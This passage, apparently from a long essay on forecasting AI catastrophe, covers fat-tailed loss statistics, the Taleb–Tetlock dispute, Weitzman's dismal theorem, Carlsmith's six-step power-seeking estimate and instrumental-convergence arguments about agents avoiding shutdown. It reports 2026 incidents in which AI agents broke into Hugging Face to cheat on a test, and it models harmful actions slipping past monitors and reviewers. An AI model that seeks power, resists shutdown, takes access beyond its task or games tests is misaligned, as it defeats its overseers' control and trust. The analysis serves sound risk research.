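Even with a perfect forecast of loss, we could not predict what future models will be able to do. OpenAI says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). At the new rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months. But OpenAI published the link between 0.76 and mathematics after seeing the results. Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, says nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

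Forecasting a catastrophe requires another step. If a catastrophe can happen only after AI reaches some level of capability, then

P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(catastrophe given capability).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that AI reaches that level by 2035, and a 5% chance of catastrophe by then if it does. Her overall estimate is 2%. If she concludes from the new loss figures that the capability is twice as likely as she thought, her estimate rises to 4%. Even if she became certain of it, her estimate would rise only to 5%, while someone who put the chance of catastrophe given that capability at 90% would end at 90%.

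The two factors are partly linked, because faster progress leaves less time to test systems and build safeguards, which might lead her to raise the 5% as well. More capable AI might also help people find and fix dangerous flaws, which would be a reason to lower it. She can't work out either adjustment from a loss curve, because two models that predict text equally well may behave very differently when told to shut down.

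## Can the probability of extreme losses be estimated from few disasters?

Even with a good forecast of what AI systems will be able to do, we may not know how much damage they could cause. For other hazards, people often estimate the worst losses from records of smaller ones. For example, a town that has never had a catastrophic flood can learn something about the risk of one from a century of ordinary floods. This is much harder when losses have a fat tail, because a short record probably contains none of the few extreme events that do most of the harm. Describing losses with a fat-tailed distribution already assumes that large losses have a probability, so the difficulty is in estimating it.

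### Fat tails and the tail index

Adding the tallest person alive to a crowd of a thousand hardly changes the crowd's average height, but adding the richest person alive changes its average wealth enormously. Wealth has a fat tail and height does not. Above some threshold L, many fat-tailed quantities roughly follow the Pareto law,

P(X above K) = (L/K)^α,

where X is the size of a loss that exceeds the threshold, K is any larger size, and α is the tail index. If α is 2, one such loss in a hundred is more than ten times the threshold, and one in a million is more than a thousand times. If α is 1, the shares rise to one in ten and one in a thousand.

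The mean of these losses is L × α/(α − 1). It is twice the threshold L when α is 2, nearly nine times L when α is 1.13, and grows without limit as α falls towards 1. This happens because large losses become rarer too slowly to offset their size. If we sort the losses into bands that each cover a doubling in size, then when α is 1, each band contains half as many losses as the band below it, but they are twice as large. Every band therefore adds the same amount to the mean, and because there is no last band, the total is infinite. When α is below 1, each band adds more than the one before. Statisticians say that the mean does not exist when α is 1 or less. The average of the recorded losses then never settles, because sooner or later a new loss is far larger than all the earlier ones.

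When α is just above 1, the mean exists, but it is hard to estimate from a record of past losses. When α is 1.13, half of the mean comes from the largest 1 in 400 losses. A record of a hundred disasters has nearly an 80% chance of containing none of these, and its average will then be far too low.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) calculate in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that when α is about 1.13, an average needs some 10¹⁴ observations to become as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a normal distribution, the thin-tailed bell curve that roughly describes heights. The number depends on how one measures reliability. In large samples of n observations, the typical error of the average is proportional to n^(1/α − 1), so halving it takes about 400 times as many observations, compared with four times as many for a normal distribution. By that measure a few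 million observations would be enough, which is still more than any record of disasters contains.

Taleb and his co-authors recommend treating any quantity with an α of 2.5 or less as impossible to forecast in practice. *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a long review of the field, repeats this advice, but this isn't independent support, because Cirillo, one of Taleb's co-authors, wrote that part of the review.

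Fat tails often come from growth. Imagine that an outbreak kills e^r people, where r depends on how fast and how long the disease spreads. If r follows an exponential distribution with rate λ, which has a thin tail, then

P(deaths above K) = P(r above ln K) = e^(−λ ln K) = K^(−λ).

So the deaths follow a Pareto law with tail index λ, even though the growth rates look moderate. AI could cause harm that multiplies in the same way, for example through a program that copies itself between computers.

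### From 25 disasters to one a thousand times larger

Suppose investigators have a record of 25 disasters above a threshold L. They can estimate α by dividing 25 by the sum of ln(loss/L) over all the disasters. If the result is 1.5, its standard error is about 1.5/√25, or 0.3, and the 95% range runs from about 0.9 to 2.1. Because α is an exponent in the Pareto law, an error in it has a larger effect the further we extrapolate beyond the record. The table gives the chance that a disaster above L will exceed various multiples of L.

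| Multiple of the threshold | If α is 2.088 | If α is 1.5 | If α is 0.912 | Highest chance divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 122 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 8 | 15 |
| 100 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 67 | 225 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 540 | 3,400 |

If the threshold were 1,000 deaths, the bottom row would give the chance of more than a million deaths. The same 25 disasters are compatible with both a 1 in 540 chance and a 1 in 1.8 million chance. A record of 100 disasters would reduce the factor of 3,400 between them to about 58, but that would require 75 more disasters.

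Taleb and colleagues are more hopeful about estimating the tail index, α, than about estimating averages. They argue that estimates of α become reliable fairly quickly and help us understand losses beyond those on record. The first point is fair, since 25 observations narrowed α to between 0.9 and 2.1. But the table shows that investigators can know α fairly well and still have very little idea how likely a loss a thousand times the threshold is.

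### Extreme value theory

The calculation above assumed that the Pareto law still holds for losses larger than any on record. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, gives a reason to expect something close to it. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high enough threshold roughly follow one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution, regardless of how the smaller losses are distributed. An analyst can therefore ignore the many small losses and fit a curve to the large ones. The Dutch use this method to design dykes for floods higher than any they have recorded.

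Cirillo and Taleb applied this method to 72 pandemics that each killed more than a thousand people and estimated an α below 1. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis and his co-authors objected that choosing only large outbreaks biased the result. Taleb and colleagues replied that studying the extremes is the purpose of the method. They also estimated α from nine random selections of 30 pandemics, and the estimate stayed about the same. This is good evidence that a few missing pandemics would not change it.

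The nine selections all came from the same past, so they are no evidence that future pandemics will resemble past ones. Basic extreme value theory assumes that one unchanging process produces all the events, past and future. Statisticians can let the process change, but then they need a theory of how it changes. Taleb and colleagues accept this for pandemics. They warn in a footnote that, because people now travel much more, the historical intervals between pandemics understate the current risk.

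The assumption is much less plausible for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, says that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, three years of incidents would come from systems whose task lengths differ by a factor of about 500. A curve fitted to all those incidents would not describe any system in use now, let alone a future one.

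### Taleb against Tetlock

Some people would rather ask skilled forecasters than fit a curve to past losses. In tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies, Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", people unusually good at estimating the probabilities of political events. Taleb and colleagues call using such contests to assess extreme risks a "masquerade".

Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, had already set out the main argument. A tournament question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a war will kill more than 100,000 people. Someone who correctly gives this a 10% chance may have no idea whether the war would kill 150,000 people or 50 million. The expected loss from events above a threshold K is

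K × P(X above K) + ∫ P(X above x) dx,

where the integral runs from K upwards. The tournament forecast supplies only the probability in the first term. With thin tails and a high threshold, the second term is small in comparison. Under a Pareto law the whole sum is α/(α − 1) times the first term, or about seven times when α is 1.16.

Large losses can become less likely while accounting for more of the expected loss. If losses follow a lognormal distribution, their logarithm is normal with standard deviation σ. With the average loss held fixed, raising σ from 1 to 3 cuts the chance of an above-average loss from 31% to 7%, but raises the share of the expected loss that comes from such events from 69% to 93%. In 2007, Taleb writes, the bank Morgan Stanley tried to protect itself against a "collapse" in property prices with a position that would gain from a mild fall and lose heavily in a severe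 one. Predicting the collapse did not protect the bank, because it also needed to know how large the fall would be. Taleb uses the traders' saying "payoff swamps probability" to sum up this view in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020).

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, answer that the tournaments were never meant to measure extreme risks. The organizers chose questions whose answers would be known soon and to which experts gave a probability of between 10% and 90%. Tetlock and his co-authors admit that there are "sound statistical reasons" to expect their methods to help less and less as events become rarer, perhaps not at all in the end. They add that neither side knows where that point lies, since nobody has tested superforecasters on extreme risks. (How one could score such forecasts is a separate problem.)

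Taleb and colleagues favour strong precautions against risks that could ruin everyone, but they admit that some claims of danger are frivolous and limit the precautions to harms that multiply and have fat tails. Tetlock and his co-authors argue that separating serious dangers from frivolous ones requires a tacit judgment of probability. Without such a judgment, people could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider, by telling a frightening enough story about it.

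Tetlock and his co-authors illustrate the trade-off with hypothetical figures for warnings about ordinary political events. To catch half of the real threats, superforecasters would raise false alarms in 16% of the cases where there was no threat, and ordinary forecasters in 31%. To catch 99% of the threats, those rates would rise to 90% and 96%. Skill therefore reduces false alarms, but only slightly when almost every threat must be caught.

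Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) replied in *The Probability Conflation*. They repeat that skill at estimating P(X above K) gives no information about the expected loss, and add a new result. Under a Pareto law, the loss exceeded with probability p is L × p^(−1/α), where L is the minimum loss. If α is one half, someone who estimates a probability of 0.5% when the right figure is 1% is off by only half a percentage point, but the corresponding loss is 40,000 times L instead of 10,000 times. When the probability itself is uncertain, the average error in the loss can be infinite. They also ask whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would help anyone make a decision.

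Taleb and Tetlock disagree about the meaning of a paper they wrote together in 2013. Tetlock now cites it as a recognition that their approaches complement each other, but Taleb says it stated "the exact opposite".

Taleb is right that assessing a risk requires the size of the harm as well as its probability, and Tetlock never showed otherwise. But Taleb and his new co-authors have no real answer to the objection about tacit probabilities. They say that decisions should depend on the shape of the whole distribution and on whether harm multiplies. Those criteria help distinguish pandemics from car crashes, but they don't settle how seriously to take a new hypothetical danger that would multiply if it were real, such as a self-copying AI system that nobody can shut down. Someone still has to judge how plausible that danger is, whether or not they put a number on it.

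### Extinction is a yes-or-no event

Much of Taleb's argument doesn't apply to human extinction. He gives elections and a single patient's survival as examples of events with true yes-or-no outcomes, and extinction is another, because either everyone dies or some people survive. The number of deaths can't exceed the world's population of about eight billion, so a 1% probability of extinction means 80 million expected deaths from extinction. An infinite mean is therefore not what makes P(doom) hard to estimate, and anyone who gives a probability of extinction has also specified the size of the loss.

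The size of the loss does matter for the other kinds of AI catastrophe. "Deaths on a global scale" could mean fifty million or five billion, and a forecaster who gives 10% for such an event hasn't said which. Permanent loss of human control is even harder to place on a scale of losses, since many people might die, or none.

Putting a limit on deaths makes the mean finite but doesn't make it easy to estimate. If every event kills at least 1,000 people, α is one half, and deaths stop at eight billion, the mean is about 5.7 million deaths per event. Half of that comes from the roughly 1 in 2,800 events that kill everyone. Estimating the mean therefore requires knowing the probability of extinction, which can't be estimated from a record of a hundred smaller events. Extending the curve that far also assumes that whatever kills the first thousand people could go on to kill the last thousand, who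 might live on remote islands or in submarines.

Estimation is even harder for AI. The table above started from 25 disasters, but AI has caused none on a remotely similar scale, so there are no comparable losses to fit a curve to. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), a paper on pricing AI services, cites the same lack of data to explain why it cannot calculate how often many customers would suffer large losses at once. It suggests using figures from cloud outages and faulty software updates instead. These could help an insurer price short-term disruption at an AI company, but they contain no information about how AI might kill people.

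Some analysts use expert judgment to estimate the probability of extreme losses. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) takes the example of an AI-driven robot that picks goods in a warehouse. The method starts with data from robots without AI, then adds a small probability of an extreme failure, with losses drawn from a generalized Pareto distribution. Experts choose that probability and the fatness of the tail, and can revise both as data arrive. This is sensible for warehouses, where experts will soon see enough failures to correct a bad guess. For a catastrophe, the experts' choice would determine the estimate. Setting the tail exponent α to 1 instead of 2 would make a loss over a thousand times the threshold where the tail begins about a thousand times more likely, and no data would show which value was right before a catastrophe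 happened.

Carpenter and colleagues argue that the difficulty starts earlier, because the standard insurance model needs a distribution of loss sizes, and specifying one "requires knowing something about what could go wrong". Theory doesn't supply this distribution either. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, studies how sudden jumps in AI systems' behaviour could produce fat-tailed losses, but notes that knowing the distribution of a system's settings does not automatically give the distribution of catastrophes.

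Insurers do have a growing record of smaller losses. Trout and colleagues report that from 2023 to 2025 an index of AI incidents roughly doubled every year, while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the period, though they warn that the data are noisy. But the worst incidents became more serious, from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. They see this as a sign of a thickening tail.

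A larger record of incidents usually contains a larger maximum loss, even when the tail stays the same. If incidents quadruple and α is 1.5, the typical largest loss grows by a factor of 4^(1/1.5), or about 2.5. The increase from a refund to a settlement that could reach millions of dollars is far larger, so Trout and colleagues may well be right, but nobody could estimate α from a few well-known lawsuits. Their figures better support a warning against judging safety by the number of incidents, since the rate can fall while the expected loss rises. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion and almost none for larger ones.

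### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Climate economists had a similar argument fifteen years earlier. They usually judged a policy by its expected costs and benefits, but Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that the expected cost of a catastrophe may be infinite. This result became known as the dismal theorem.

Martin Weitzman asked how much people should give up today for one more unit of consumption in a distant future that climate change might have ruined. An extra unit is worth more to people who have less. In his model, if consumption falls to e^(−z) times today's level, an extra unit is worth e^(ηz), where η measures aversion to risk. If z follows a normal distribution with a known spread, the probability of larger losses falls fast enough as z grows that the expected value of the extra unit is finite.

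But nobody knows the spread, and people have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, n. Allowing for this uncertainty turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, whose tail falls only as fast as z^(−(n + k)), where k represents what people knew beforehand. The expected value then depends on adding up

e^(ηz) × z^(−(n + k))

over all values of z. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the sum is infinite however large n is. Taken literally, people should give up everything they have today for a little more security in the future. More data doesn't help, because no finite record contains enough extreme events to thin the tail. To get a finite answer, Weitzman had to add a limit that reflects the value people place on the survival of civilization, and the answer then depended heavily on that value.

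William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) that the theorem depends on two strong assumptions: losses must have no limit as consumption approaches zero, and the tail must be fat enough. If losses have no limit, a society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 10^(−1,000,000), which no real society would do.

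Putting numbers into Weitzman's formula supports Nordhaus. If η is 2 and n + k is 20, the expression shrinks until z reaches 10, then grows. At that point consumption is already down to 1/22,000 of today's level, so the infinity comes entirely from differences between outcomes that nobody could survive.

Nordhaus also estimated the tail from data by fitting a Pareto law to falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He got a tail index of about 4.2, or 2.4 for the most severe falls. With an index of 3, the theorem would require an η of at least 4, which is more aversion to risk than people normally show. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a ruined country can get trade and aid from its neighbours, which a ruined world would not have. Nordhaus also used ice cores covering 400,000 years to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide would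 cause at most about 12°C of warming.

Weitzman wrote in 2011 that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his argument than to the particular mathematics. Those ideas hold even if the expected loss is finite. If a catastrophe would be bad enough, its small and poorly known probability can matter more to a decision than everything economists can measure well. The same is true of AI extinction, where the number of deaths has a limit but there is no equivalent of ice cores for estimating how likely extinction is. Nordhaus accepted that extreme events need careful attention even where the theorem fails, and his examples included earthquakes, financial crises, asteroids and "robotic enslavement".

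## Can structural arguments limit the probability without past cases?

Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to threaten civilization, but scientists can still estimate how often one happens. They combine counts of small impacts with a structural argument, meaning one that limits or shifts a probability by reasoning about causes, incentives or logical relations. Structural arguments about AI have much less theory behind them.

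### What physics adds to a count

Narayanan and Kapoor explain the asteroid estimate in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can estimate how often much larger impacts should happen. To find how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe, they use data from nuclear tests to calculate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world.

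To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose impacts of some small size happen once a year, and every tenfold increase in energy makes them eight times rarer. If a catastrophe takes a million times as much energy, which is six tenfold increases, one should happen about every 8⁶ (roughly 260,000) years. The chance of one in the next century is then about 0.04%.

This kind of extrapolation gave very uncertain results for a record of 25 disasters. It works better for asteroids because thousands of impacts determine the slope of the curve far more precisely, and the same physics applies to large rocks and small ones. Asteroids also stay much the same, while developers redesign AI systems every few months.

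Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no comparable theory, because the unknowns concern technological progress and governance rather than a physical system. Some forecasters have tried to calculate the computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions far weaker than those behind the asteroid estimate, and they point out that the calculation does not address loss of control.

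A reader who commented on their essay adds that AI lacks a baseline. We can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, and then how much a defence would lower that chance. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable anyway, since customers want products that follow instructions. A forecaster can still estimate what will happen given what people are likely to do, so the reader goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here. But two forecasters who expect different amounts of safety work will give different numbers even if they agree about everything else.

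No theory of AI lets us calculate the probability of catastrophe the way physics does for an asteroid impact. But even a rough account of how a catastrophe would happen can rule out some combinations of beliefs.

### What logic rules out

If a catastrophe requires several things to happen, it can't be more likely than the least likely of them. If any one of several things would cause it, it can't be less likely than the likeliest of them. For two events A and B,

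P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

P(A or B) ≥ the larger of P(A) and P(B).

These limits hold however A and B are related. P(A or B) also has an upper limit, which is P(A) + P(B). Nadia, the analyst who gave 5%, 3% and 2% to her three routes to catastrophe, must therefore put the probability of catastrophe by at least one of them between 5% and 10%, even if she has no idea how much they overlap.

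The limits can be very wide. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that companies build an AI system capable of taking control and a 30% chance that safeguards fail. The chance that both happen could be anything from 0% to 30%. To narrow it down, she has to estimate how likely the safeguards are to fail if companies build such a system, which she can't deduce from the other two probabilities.

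### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to fill in such numbers. In 2021 he estimated the chance that, by 2070, power-seeking AI systems would permanently disempower almost all of humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. He divided the event into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to estimate the same steps. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares their answers with his.

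The table gives both sets of figures and shows what happens if we move all of Carlsmith's by 15 percentage points, stopping at 100%.

| Step | Carlsmith | 15 points lower | 15 points higher | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that plan, understand how power works and beat the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 65% | 95% | 90% |
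| Building safe ones is much harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 25% | 55% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 80% | 25% |
| This grows until almost all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 25% | 55% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 100% | 40% |
| All six | 5.1% | 0.8% | 18.4% | 0.2% |

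Multiplying these figures does not require the steps to be independent, because each figure is the probability of a step given the earlier ones. But few people could say with confidence that any of the figures is right to within 15 points, and changes of that size move the total from 0.8% to 18%. We can't count on errors in different steps to cancel out, because people who are too gloomy about one step are often too gloomy about the others.

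Errors of the same size matter most in the least likely steps. Lowering the third step from 40% to 25% reduces Carlsmith's total to 3.2%, while lowering the last from 95% to 80% reduces it only to 4.3%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, could not find an account of which steps Carlsmith had changed. Small increases would have been enough, since raising the probabilities of the first five steps to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10.4%.

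The first two steps also look more likely now than in 2021, since companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. If we treat both steps as certain, Carlsmith's other figures give 9.9% and the superforecasters' give 0.3%. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps. Their total is lower because they thought people would probably prevent trillion-dollar failures and would almost certainly contain any that happened.

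Carlsmith regards the last step as largely a philosophical question rather than a forecast. If we count permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe in itself, we can leave that step out. His original estimate then becomes 5.4% and the superforecasters' becomes 0.5%, so the gap between them shrinks from a factor of 25 to a factor of 10.

### Does a long chain make the answer too low?

Critics of this method call it the multi-stage fallacy. They say that people are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, so adding steps lowers the total whatever the facts are. If someone never goes above 80%, six steps give a total of at most 26%, and twelve give at most 7%. People may also estimate a step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, safeguards have failed badly, and a forecaster who doesn't fully imagine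 that world will give the next step too low a probability.

One check is to ask people for the total directly. The superforecasters' answers to each step multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. That fits the objection, although the median answers to each step needn't multiply to the median total, even if every forecaster is consistent. Bates found a smaller gap in his own survey, where the steps multiplied to 18.7% and people's direct estimates averaged 23.2%.

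Defenders of the method rightly reply that some events require many things to go wrong, and that using fewer steps can hide this. The number of steps doesn't make an estimate wrong, but a forecaster who gets very different answers from long and short versions of the same argument has made a mistake in at least one of them.

A more serious objection is that Carlsmith's six steps describe only one way for AI to cause a catastrophe. Other kinds, such as people using AI to make a weapon, don't require all six. If his figures are right, multiplying them therefore gives a lower limit on the probability of AI catastrophe in general.

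We could also list what has to go well for humanity to keep control. Suppose it keeps control if and only if researchers learn to make advanced AI safe, every major developer uses their methods, and governments stop anyone who doesn't. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of keeping control is 51%, and the chance of losing it is 49%. Here, the same habit of avoiding extreme probabilities makes the risk look high instead of low.

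In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the forum version of Bates's essay, one reader argues that AI risk is more like this, with many ways to fail. Bates answers that people who think so should publish their own model instead of calling models like his biased. His challenge is reasonable because the dispute is about what survival requires, and others could check a published model.

### When people disagree about the steps

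Bates was more interested in how disagreement affects a product of probabilities. He asked 42 people who follow AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in an argument adapted from Carlsmith's, which leads to catastrophe from out-of-control AGI and assumes that someone builds AGI. He ran 5,000 simulations, each of which took a random respondent's answer for every step and multiplied the answers. About half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% were at 50% or more. Their geometric mean was 1.6%, far below the 18.7% he got by averaging the answers to each step and then multiplying the averages. He concluded that the risk is probably under 3%.

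The results cluster at the low end because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Six steps at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. If we change one step to 10% and another to 100%, the average hardly changes, but the product falls to 1.3%.

This effect is real, but it doesn't make 1.6% the probability of catastrophe. Suppose you think the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 19.9%. A fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar in a catastrophe is the ordinary average, 10 cents, whereas the geometric mean is about 1.4 cents. When a commenter asked Bates to recalculate with ordinary averages for each step, the product was 9.74%. It was lower than 18.7% because his earlier averages had given extra weight to answers near 0% and 100%. Bates accepted that the geometric mean might not be the best summary, and said his main point was that any single number is misleading.

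It isn't clear that his simulations show the spread of possible worlds either. The same commenter imagines two people who both give humanity a 50% chance. One thinks something like a coin toss will decide the outcome. The other thinks making AI safe is either very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance, and can't tell which. Only the second person believes in safe worlds and dangerous worlds, but Bates's method treats the two people identically because it measures how much the respondents disagree.

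Bates also warns that the method fails if the steps are correlated. Suppose one forecaster gives 90% to each of three steps and another gives 10% to each. Multiplying each forecaster's answers gives 73% and 0.1%, which average 36.5%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of only 12.5%, because it combines one person's high answers with the other's low ones. His survey shows signs of this problem. The respondents gave 19 answers below 10%, and if these had been scattered at random, probably nobody would have given three or more, but three people did.

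The survey is more useful for identifying which step most needs research. Respondents who called themselves experts gave a 76% chance that a misbehaving AI would disempower humanity, compared with 57% among all respondents. The two groups gave similar estimates for the other steps. Bates thinks research on whether people could contain such a system would reveal more about the overall risk than research on any other step.

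### Why most goals favour staying switched on

Carlsmith's fourth step assumes that some AI systems would seek power even though nobody wanted them to. The main reason to expect this is instrumental convergence, the idea that resources and survival are useful for almost any goal. A system built to prove theorems and one built to sell shoes would both do better with more computers, and neither could achieve anything if someone switched it off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, which concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such things. The paper adds that this can be dangerous even if an agent doesn't dislike people, because anyone who can override it is an obstacle to its goals.

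In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this idea into a theorem. Suppose, for example, that an agent can let someone shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Any four different values can be assigned to these outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of them, and one of the other outcomes gets it in 18. So under three quarters of the possible goals, the agent does better by staying on, whatever the four values are. This share grows with the number of outcomes the agent can reach by staying on.

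The theorem assumes an agent that always chooses the best action for a fixed goal. Developers train AI models by adjusting them until they behave well on examples, and nobody has shown that this produces such an agent.

The share of goals also depends on how we count outcomes. If we treat the three outcomes as one, only half of the goals favour staying on. If we divide them into thirty, 97% do. Walley had the same problem with his bag of marbles. Even if the outcomes are real differences in the world and not just labels, as a defender of the theorem could argue, a share of possible goals isn't a probability, because developers don't choose goals at random. If training had a 90% chance of producing an agent that values obeying a shutdown order above all else, and otherwise produced one with a random goal, the chance of an agent that prefers to stay on would be 7.5%.

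Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems support a claim strong enough to show that power-seeking AI is a serious existential risk. One gap, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), is that Bostrom's claim covers a wide range of situations, while a catastrophe requires agents to avoid shutdown in the particular situations where their actions would be catastrophic. An agent might avoid shutdown in most situations but accept it in those.

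Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks there is important truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, although he does not defend the whole argument for catastrophe. He argues that the idea is a better guide to what AI agents will do when they have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of achieving its goal under human supervision. If it tries to take control, it will achieve the goal if it succeeds and fail completely if it doesn't. Power would be useful to this agent whatever its chance of success, but trying to take it makes sense only if that chance is above 60%. To predict whether an agent will try to take power, we therefore also need to know how likely the attempt is to work and what the agent would give up by trying.

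*The Veto Variable* similarly accepts that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough for a prediction. The concession is part of a reply to the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who had argued that choosing desires at random creates a bias towards some actions but doesn't guarantee them. The paper still maintains that its own argument doesn't depend on how goals are distributed.

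The incidents of 2026 are a reason to raise the probability of Carlsmith's fourth step somewhat, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did it only to cheat on a test. But agents that take whatever access a task requires are weaker evidence than agents that gather resources for later use. The incidents also don't show how much to raise the probability, because nobody knows how such behaviour changes when an agent has a real chance of getting away with it.

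### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers have more systematic ways to work out how accidents could happen. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains how these could be adapted to AI. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of failures that would cause it. An event tree starts from a single event, such as a company releasing a model with weak safeguards, and works forwards to what might follow. Nuclear engineers have used both since the 1970s.

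Suppose a harmful action by an AI system does damage only if both an automatic monitor and a human reviewer miss it. If each misses 10% of such actions and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% get through. But an action that fools the monitor may also be harder for the reviewer to spot. If the monitor still misses 10% and the reviewer misses half of those, 5% get through. The safeguards are arranged the same way in both cases, but the share of harmful actions that get through differs by a factor of five.

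*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, even though an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Correcting for this is laborious because the number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten. Analysts can use a Bayesian network, a diagram that gives the probability of each event for every combination of its causes, but an event with ten yes-or-no causes then needs 1,024 probabilities. Standard Bayesian networks also can't represent feedback, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other.

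The probabilities themselves mostly come from experts. In one study that Touzet and colleagues describe, cybersecurity specialists looked at tasks of increasing difficulty. For each level of difficulty, they estimated how likely attackers would be to complete one step of an attack with an AI model that could solve such tasks. Specialists can at least compare that step with attacks they have seen. Loss of control has no similar cases to compare with, and the work on it is less advanced. In 2017 Barrett and Baum drew fault trees of the main routes to a catastrophe from superintelligent AI, but did not quantify them.

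Fault trees also work best when people know how a system's parts can fail. Engineers can list the pumps and valves in a reactor, but AI developers have no such list because a model's internal workings come from training, not from piece-by-piece design. Jackson and colleagues add that any set of scenarios covers only part of what could go wrong, so many current estimates may be lower limits, which makes them a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

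The hardest problem is checking whether such a model is right. Flood models can be compared with real floods, but the catastrophes in these models haven't happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. The workshop's participants suggested testing single steps instead. For example, researchers can give novice hackers access to an AI model, measure how much more they achieve, and compare the result with what the experts predicted. Such tests could correct some of the inputs, but they can't show whether the tree is missing an important route.

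Some participants wanted to use AI models in place of scarce human experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the systems making the estimates would be the same kind as those being assessed.

They see more promise in comparing several imperfect models. Two models might give very different figures for expected damage but agree on which of three safeguards would reduce it most. That agreement is useful even if neither figure is right, unless the models share a mistaken assumption.

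### What an extreme estimate requires

Structural arguments can't produce a probability of AI catastrophe unless people supply some of the numbers by judgment, and any resulting bounds are only as good as those numbers. The arguments are more useful for showing what someone has to believe to hold an extreme view.

Yampolskiy puts the probability of catastrophe at 99.99%. A catastrophe can't be more likely than anything it requires, and every route requires people to build sufficiently powerful AI and then fail to prevent the disaster. His estimate therefore leaves a combined probability of at most 1 in 10,000 for all the ways of avoiding it, including governments halting development, researchers finding a reliable method of control, and AI systems turning out not to seek power. The arguments for instrumental convergence don't come close to justifying that. Even Bostrom, in his version, concludes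 only that many agents are likely to seek power.

Andreessen's 0% is correct only if every route to catastrophe contains an impossible step. Even a probability of one in a million is hard to defend. To get a figure that low from Carlsmith's six steps, with the first two treated as certain, the other four would have to average about 3% each. The superforecasters, who were much less worried than Carlsmith, gave those four steps 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%.

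This still leaves a wide range. It can't show whether Carlsmith's 10% or the superforecasters' 1% is closer to the truth, because Carlsmith and the superforecasters considered the same six steps and disagreed about how likely those steps were.

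## How have risk estimates for first-of-a-kind technologies fared?

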